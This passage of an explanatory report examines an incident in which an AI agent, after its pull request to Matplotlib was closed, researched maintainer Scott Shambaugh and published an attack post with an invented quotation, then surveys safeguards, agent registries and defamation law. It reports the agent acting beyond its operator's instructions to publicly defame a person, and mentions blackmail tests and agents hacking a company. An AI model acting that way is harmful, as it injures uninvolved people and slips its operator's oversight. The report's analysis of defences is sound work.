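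Maintainers can also write "denounce", with or without a reason, and the software adds the person to the same file with a minus sign. A project can block only these people. In *Vouch*, mitchellh calls the system experimental.

Vouch would probably have closed MJ Rathbun's pull request within moments, before Shambaugh had to decide anything. Vouch automatically lets "bots" through, but on GitHub that label usually means a registered app, and MJ Rathbun seems to have used an ordinary account. The agent might still have written an angry post about the closure, but it would have had less reason to write one about Shambaugh.

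The drawback is that newcomers have to win a maintainer's approval before they can show what they can do. This is awkward for a project that offers good first issues, because the people it most wants to attract are strangers to its maintainers. Shy people and those with little English may not bother. Wolf admits that restrictions can most hurt first-time contributors acting in good faith, and says this is why GitHub made its own controls optional.

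Vetting also takes up maintainers' time, and a language model can write a friendly introduction as easily as it writes code. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) proposes asking newcomers for a small sign of real engagement that is easy for a person who cares about the project but tedious for anyone submitting in bulk. It is hard to find a sign that agents can't fake. The paper warns that the easiest protections will narrow the routes by which people have joined open source for decades.

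Projects can share their Vouch files so that a contributor whom one project trusts doesn't have to start again at the next. In *Show HN*, the developer rosslazer described collecting every public Vouch file on GitHub and using them to score each person, giving more weight to approvals from popular projects. He planned to let other projects use the scores to approve people automatically. But a project can trust the wrong person, as XZ Utils did with Jia Tan, and sharing approvals would spread that mistake to other projects.

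A few projects avoid vetting by turning down all outside code. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes maintainers who use AI heavily themselves but accept no code from outsiders, whether a person or a model wrote it. An agent would find it hard to accuse such a project of prejudice against AI, but beginners would be unable to contribute code.

A reader of The Shamblog suggested charging agents the equivalent of $100 in bitcoin for each pull request. The fee might well have deterred MJ Rathbun's operator, but it would only work on agents that identify themselves as agents. Another reader worried that a determined agent might extort the money from somebody.

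### Asking before publishing

OpenClaw's default instructions have changed since the attack and now tell agents to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. OpenClaw's developers could add a rule against publishing anything about a named person without the operator's approval. That rule would cover MJ Rathbun's post more clearly, because the operator had asked for a blog but not an article about Shambaugh. But operators can change the defaults, and MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md was already missing its warnings about public posts.

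Written rules also depend on the model following them. Curtis, a reader of The Shamblog, wrote that an agent with only written rules has "a suggestion box" instead of a firewall. Another reader, Nenad N, made a similar point. Both were promoting their own agent software, but their idea is good. In Curtis's design, the model can't carry out an important action itself. It sends a request to a separate program, which waits for a person to approve it. Curtis says this would have kept the attack post in a queue as a draft.

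Deciding what to hold for approval is difficult. An agent working on GitHub constantly mentions people, because it replies to them by username. If every reply needed approval, the operator would get dozens of requests and probably start approving them without reading them. MJ Rathbun's operator was already telling it not to ask him about comments. Holding new web pages and letting ordinary replies through would make more sense, though a reply can contain an attack too.

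The software would also have to recognize when the agent is publishing, since pushing files to GitHub can put up a web page. An operator can avoid this problem by keeping the website under their own account and letting the agent change it only through pull requests, so that a new post goes online only when the operator merges it. GitHub already has the tools for this, and the operator would have to review the agent's pull requests, the same work the agent was asking of Shambaugh.

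GitHub (2026) began testing a similar approval step in July for agents that projects use to sort their own issues. The agent can suggest a label or propose closing an issue, with a reason and a confidence rating of high, medium or low. GitHub applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the rest for a person to review. That works for labels, which are easy to correct, but it would be a poor way to screen accusations, because MJ Rathbun wrote about Shambaugh's motives with complete certainty.

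Requiring the operator's approval for web pages might well have stopped the attack post, though not the pull request. He says he hadn't read the post. Its title alone, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, should have made him look more closely. He might have approved it anyway, given how little attention he was paying.

Some people doubt that OpenClaw would still be worth using with safeguards like this. Shambaugh quotes Dania Durnas, a writer at Aikido Security, who argues that making it safe means "removing its claws" and ending up with ChatGPT again. That may be true if an agent can't touch files or run commands, but it is much less true if the agent has to wait before it publishes a blog post. MJ Rathbun could have gone on fixing bugs in the meantime.

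### Refusals by the model

Larson wrote the day after the attack that this kind of abuse was preventable and that AI companies needed better safeguards. The model could have declined to search Shambaugh's history for material to use against him, to write the post, or to publish it. The searches looked harmless on their own, since maintainers also look up contributors' past work. By the time the agent was ready to publish, the model had the whole text, including the made-up thought and the claims about Shambaugh's feelings.

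Without refusing outright, the model could have removed the name, the guesses about motive and the invented quotation, and published an argument that projects should judge code on its merits. If models refused to criticize anyone by name, they would be useless to a contributor who had actually suffered discrimination, and to most journalists.

Companies have trained newer models to behave better in related situations. Anthropic reports no blackmail on its standard test from any Claude model since Haiku 4.5, and Apertus 1.5 mostly refused to invent a lawsuit against a real person. But at least one model that passed the blackmail test, Haiku 4.5, came out in October 2025, before the attack, and nobody knows which model wrote the post about Shambaugh. Blackmail is also recognizable as a threat, whereas MJ Rathbun presented its attack as a justified complaint, so training against one may not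 prevent the other.

The operator was also switching between companies' models, so if one had refused, the next might have agreed.

### What operators can get around

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and retrain it. A company can't cut off somebody who uses one, and the user can train out the refusals. Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that the large labs' safety filters are important but don't help against models running on people's own machines. Open-weight models will also improve, so operators will lose less by using one instead of the best commercial model.

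OpenClaw's developers can't switch agents off either. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that there is no central server between an agent and its user. A safer version protects people only if operators install it and leave the safeguards on. Many probably would, because most people don't want their agent to embarrass them. Better defaults are therefore worthwhile, even though they won't stop somebody who wants to harass a maintainer.

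An agent still needs accounts on other people's websites, and those are harder for an operator to control. GitHub can suspend an agent's account whatever model it runs on. The agent or its operator could then open another, but GitHub allows each person only one free machine account, which would help if GitHub can enforce the limit. On Moltbook, which lacked such limits, security researchers found about 17,000 people behind the agents, an average of 88 agents each. One of the researchers showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

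Suspending accounts one at a time is not much help to someone targeted by hundreds of bots. A reader of The Shamblog wrote that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her on social media, and that she ended up shutting down her own accounts.

An operator could also put the attack on a website that GitHub doesn't own. GitHub could then remove the agent's comments and suspend its account, but the post would stay up until the other host acted. Removing the comments would still help, because an attack on an unknown website may get very few readers without a link from a busy project.

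## Can the people who run agents be identified and held responsible?

Nobody has publicly named MJ Rathbun's operator. He apologized anonymously and shut the agent down, and there is no sign that he has faced legal consequences. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that he had found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

A lawsuit might identify the operator. Shambaugh told Weiss that someone would have to subpoena GitHub for the account's email address, then subpoena Google, and so on. To do this, Shambaugh would have to sue an unnamed defendant, and many US courts require evidence of a valid claim before they identify an anonymous speaker. Many states also allow only a year to sue for defamation, so the deadline for this post in those states would be February 2027.

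### What Shambaugh proposed

In a post on The Shamblog the week after the attack, Shambaugh called for policy on "AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability", and for platforms to have a duty to enforce it. People could then tell that an account belongs to an agent and, if necessary, find out who owns it. The owner would be held responsible for what the agent does.

These proposals depend on one another. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, but that gave Shambaugh no way to find its owner. Finding the owner would achieve little if the law didn't hold that person responsible.

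Shambaugh said he would write more about this soon but doesn't seem to have published a detailed version. He explained the idea most fully on the Hard Fork podcast episode *The Pentagon vs. Anthropic + An A.I. Agent Slandered Me* (2026), where he compared it to license plates. A plate lets the authorities find a car's owner when something goes wrong, without slowing the car down or displaying the owner's name. As in the Matplotlib thread, he held the operator ultimately responsible, though he said nobody had really settled how much responsibility belonged to AI companies or the makers of agent software. In March he told Weiss that insurers should push for a legal framework, because a risk is hard to insure when nobody knows who is responsible.

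### Was the attack post defamatory?

US defamation law varies by state. In general, the person suing has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and harmed their reputation.

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a fact that someone could prove false. Courts are more protective when writers give the facts behind their opinion, because readers can then judge for themselves. MJ Rathbun partly did this by describing the closed pull request and listing Shambaugh's merged work.

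| Line in the attack post | Fact or opinion? | Weakness as a defamation claim |
|---|---|---|
| "It's insecurity, plain and simple" | Probably opinion | Nobody can prove what he felt |
| He was protecting a "little fiefdom" | Opinion | It is an insult, not a checkable claim |
| Matplotlib merged his 25% speedup but not the agent's 36% one | Fact | It is true, though the comparison is misleading |
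| He closed the request out of prejudice | Mostly opinion | He did close it because the contributor was an agent |
| "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" | Possibly a false fact | Readers may see it as rhetoric |

The invented thought is the best basis for a defamation claim. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a made-up quotation can be defamatory if it materially changes the meaning of what the person said. But a reader could take the line as the agent's guess at what Shambaugh was thinking, and worrying about being replaced by AI is not very shameful.

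Shambaugh told Weiss he didn't think the post was libelous. He said the false parts weren't seriously damaging, and some of the damaging parts were technically true but would reflect badly on him only if the author had been a person rather than software, since it would be wrong to turn someone away for the kind of person they are.

Shambaugh would also have trouble proving harm. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person who shows only that the defendant was careless generally has to prove actual injury if the subject is of public concern. Coverage mostly favored Shambaugh, and he hasn't reported losing a job or any income. His case would probably fail, but an operator would face a much greater risk of liability if their agent falsely accused a maintainer of taking bribes or planting malicious code.

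### Who is the publisher if nobody read the post?

The agent can't be the defendant. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar view of the federal hacking law. According to the technology policy site Techdirt, it ruled that a person, not the AI tool, does the "accessing", so courts still have to determine which person that is.

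The operator is the obvious person to hold responsible for the attack post, since he had told the agent to blog. He says he didn't read the post, but publication in defamation law doesn't have to be deliberate. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of US common law that judges often follow, says it is enough that a negligent act communicates the defamatory statement to someone other than the person it is about. Giving an agent a public blog and never checking what it writes about people could well count as negligent.

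The operator could reply that he had no reason to expect an attack. That defense was more plausible in February, because nothing quite like the attack had happened before and his instructions seemed fairly tame. Later operators will find it harder to make, because the publicity about MJ Rathbun has shown what can happen.

*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers, deployers or users can escape responsibility for harm by saying that the AI acted by itself. California law has barred this defense since January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

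### Is careless supervision enough?

How much fault a plaintiff has to prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning the defendant didn't take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it.

Shambaugh would probably count as a private person. He has a public role as a maintainer, but he told Hard Fork that he had never really been a public person. The publicity after the attack shouldn't change that, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants can't turn someone into a public figure through the defamation itself.

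Under the negligence standard, a jury could reasonably find the operator careless based on his own account of how little he supervised the agent.

The actual malice standard would favor the operator, because he could hardly have doubted a statement he never read. This gives operators a bad incentive to ignore what their agents draft about public figures, since reading the drafts makes them easier to sue. Courts do treat deliberately avoiding the truth as evidence of malice, but only if the defendant suspected there was something to avoid.

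Recent cases about AI-generated defamation have mostly involved chatbot companies. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement in an answer to a journalist. The journalist didn't believe it. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it can make mistakes, and found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor harm. An agent's operator would have a weaker defense, because readers of the agent's blog post don't see the warnings that the AI company gives its users.

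Robby Starbuck settled his case against Meta in August 2025, so it produced no ruling on the issue. He has also sued Google. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses his "sensational" theory of actual malice, which relies on incriminating statements that Google's chatbot allegedly made about the company. MJ Rathbun's log, in which the agent called its post a counterattack, would not support a similar argument about its operator, because the log is no evidence of what the operator knew and a language model's statements about another party's knowledge are unreliable.

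Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about preventing harm by agents. They argue that ordinary software design, particularly the split between a program that makes requests and a server that answers them, can constrain an agent, possibly more tightly than the law constrains human agents. GitHub's servers, for instance, can refuse a request whatever the agent decides. This works well for blocking an account but less well for spotting defamation, because a server handles a false accusation like any other text file.

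### Can the target sue the website?

In the United States, the target usually can't hold the website liable. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have applied this rule even when the site knew about the post and left it up, so a defamation suit against GitHub would almost certainly have failed.

Section 230 protects users who pass on someone else's words but not the author of a post, so an operator might argue that the AI company's model wrote the text and he only hosted it. The argument seems weak when he set up the agent to write the blog, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

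Congress could change the rule. Roll Call (2026) reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would end the protections for hosts of user-generated content and impose a duty of care on AI developers. Without those protections, GitHub would have a strong reason to remove an attack post quickly, but also to remove accurate criticism whenever somebody complained, because checking each claim would take more work than deleting the post.

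German law is less favorable to the companies. Techdirt reports that a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely connected two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked sources supported its claims. The court held Google directly responsible because it considered the summaries Google's own content.

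The ruling concerned a company's own product, but a hobbyist whose agent writes a blog is in a similar position if generated text counts as the statement of whoever offers it to the public. German courts can also order someone to stop repeating a false claim without finding them at fault, which would help a target who mainly wants the post removed. Hosts in the EU also face more legal risk, because under the Digital Services Act they can lose their liability protection if they know a post is illegal and don't act promptly.

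### How an agent identifier would work

While looking for the operator, Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would let them show that they controlled the account without giving their name. Technical proposals for identifying agents use a more secure version of this idea.

In one existing system, Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator keeps a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. The bot signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can forge the signature without the private key. Tech Policy Press compares this to a police officer showing a badge that people can check, rather than someone in a costume claiming to be one. The signature shows which key-holder sent the request, but somebody still has to connect the key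 to a person.

A registry could make that connection. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators:

1. The operator registers the agent with an independent registry, which records the person or company legally responsible for it.
2. The registry issues a pseudonymous identifier, which the agent shows to websites.
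3. The website can ignore the identifier, check that it is valid, or ask for more details, such as what the agent has permission to do.
4. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive records and release them only through a legal process if the agent causes harm.

The identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that an agent has a different one for each site it uses, so GitHub and Moltbook couldn't link an agent's activity just by comparing identifiers. If GitHub had required one from MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh would have seen a code instead of a name, and a court could have ordered the registry to identify the operator. He would have needed only that one order, instead of a series of subpoenas that might not have identified anyone.

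The registry could also list the models an agent uses, which might have helped show whose model wrote the attack post. But agents are easy to copy, so the registry would have to track copies and merged versions. Otherwise, a thousand copies of a registered agent could share the same identifier.

Researchers had been proposing parts of this for some time. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that enforcers will need ways to identify people who cause harm with agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests building on OpenID, a standard that lets people use one account to log in to many sites. Hadfield (2026) calls for legal registration of autonomous agents, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that assigning liability requires first working out which AI did what. Dyson's *A critical and timely question* describes a coalition's plan to run a registry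 of web addresses ending in .agent.

Engineers are still working on standards for identifying AI agents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the subject was a recurring theme at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

An identifier also doesn't show what an agent will do. Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identifier lets a website know who is visiting but not whether to allow the visit. A registered MJ Rathbun could have published the same post, though its operator might have supervised it more closely if he had known that a court could find him.

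### Which laws cover a hobbyist?

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts warn existing US law may not cover agents that go rogue. Most new AI laws regulate companies, so they do little about someone running an agent at home.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Can it cover an individual operator? | Would it have covered this case? |
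|---|---|---|---|
| State defamation law | In force | Yes | Perhaps, but the claim looks weak |
| California's rule against blaming the AI | In force | Yes | It would remove one defense, if California law applied |
| AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | In force or starting in January 2027 | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Not for purely personal use | Probably not |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Pending | Yes | Probably not |
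| AI AGENT Act | Pending | Yes, in some cases | Probably not |

The state safety laws apply to developers of advanced models. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", such as those causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An attack on one maintainer is far below that threshold.

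Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that companies are liable to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for what their autonomous agents do. But the FTC is a consumer protection agency, so it is unlikely to pursue a hobbyist who sells nothing. A California law on undisclosed bots, in effect since 2019, covers individuals, but only when they use a bot to deceive people about a sale or an election.

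The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a US House bill by Laurel Lee of Florida, comes closer to the Matplotlib case. It would apply to any "person", and its definition of a bot includes AI agents. It would ban undisclosed bots that are likely to impair or burden a website's operation, as well as some attempts to pass a bot off as human. The FTC could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could also sue.

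MJ Rathbun would probably have been legal under this bill. Its website identified it as an agent, and one pull request hardly burdens GitHub, even if it takes up a volunteer's time. An operator who flooded projects with code from agents posing as people would be at more legal risk. The bill would require operators to disclose that a bot is a bot and what it is for, but not who owns it.

Under the June draft of US Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the providers who must register with the FTC would include people who run an agent only for themselves. CyberScoop reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that federal standards would cover how to check an agent's identity and keep auditable records of its actions.

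But the bill is mainly about giving people's agents access to big platforms. Registration is a condition of using special connections that platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to provide. GitHub may not be big enough, and MJ Rathbun used an ordinary account anyway. Most of an agent's duties under the draft protect its own user, so they would do little for a stranger it attacks.

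### Anonymity, evasion and the cost to hobbyists

Requiring agents to identify themselves could endanger anonymous speech, which the US Constitution protects. Websites can't reliably tell agents from people, so a rule meant for agents could force everyone to prove who they are. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people may have to prove they are not agents.

Their answer is to collect little data and require a legal process before anyone can see a name. That would stop an angry contributor from unmasking a maintainer, but it would offer less protection against a hostile government that can order the disclosure or someone who hacks the registry. Requiring identifiers only for accounts that declare themselves to be agents would protect anonymous people better, but would also let an agent avoid the rule by posing as a person.

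Some operators will evade any identification system. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, reports encounters with people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of agents accountable to nobody. Operators couldn't avoid identifiers just by switching to an open-weight model, because a website can require one from any agent. Agents that pose as people are again the larger problem.

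A registry would work best on operators who are careless but not malicious. MJ Rathbun's operator may have been careless in this way, since he let his agent identify itself openly. But he also tried to hide his own identity, so he might have refused to register, and GitHub would then have needed to block the agent.

Foreign operators are harder to sue, because an American subpoena may have no force where they live. A website can refuse unregistered agents from any country, but operators could pick a registry that barely checks names, so websites would have to decide which registries to trust. Something similar happens with web addresses. Dyson, founding chair of the body that oversees them, writes that the body leaves the details of registrants' identities to each registry.

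The burden on hobbyists depends on which activities require an identifier. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter checks for riskier actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Someone whose agent sorts their email wouldn't need to do anything. Submitting a small code change also seems low-risk, but if it didn't require an identifier, MJ Rathbun could have reached Matplotlib without one. GitHub could instead require one before an agent publishes a website, which would affect fewer hobbyists and still cover the attack post.

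For people who supervise their agents, liability for carelessness is a lighter burden than registration. An operator who reads everything an agent writes about a named person before it goes online has much less reason to fear a lawsuit.

A target who learns the operator's name would still have to go to court. Shambaugh told Weiss that a court process of a couple of years is too slow, and that the legal system is built for offenders who each have only a few targets. Victims who know who is responsible may also decide not to sue. Newsroom America reports that Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI after OpenAI's agents hacked it, and a volunteer has far less money for lawyers.
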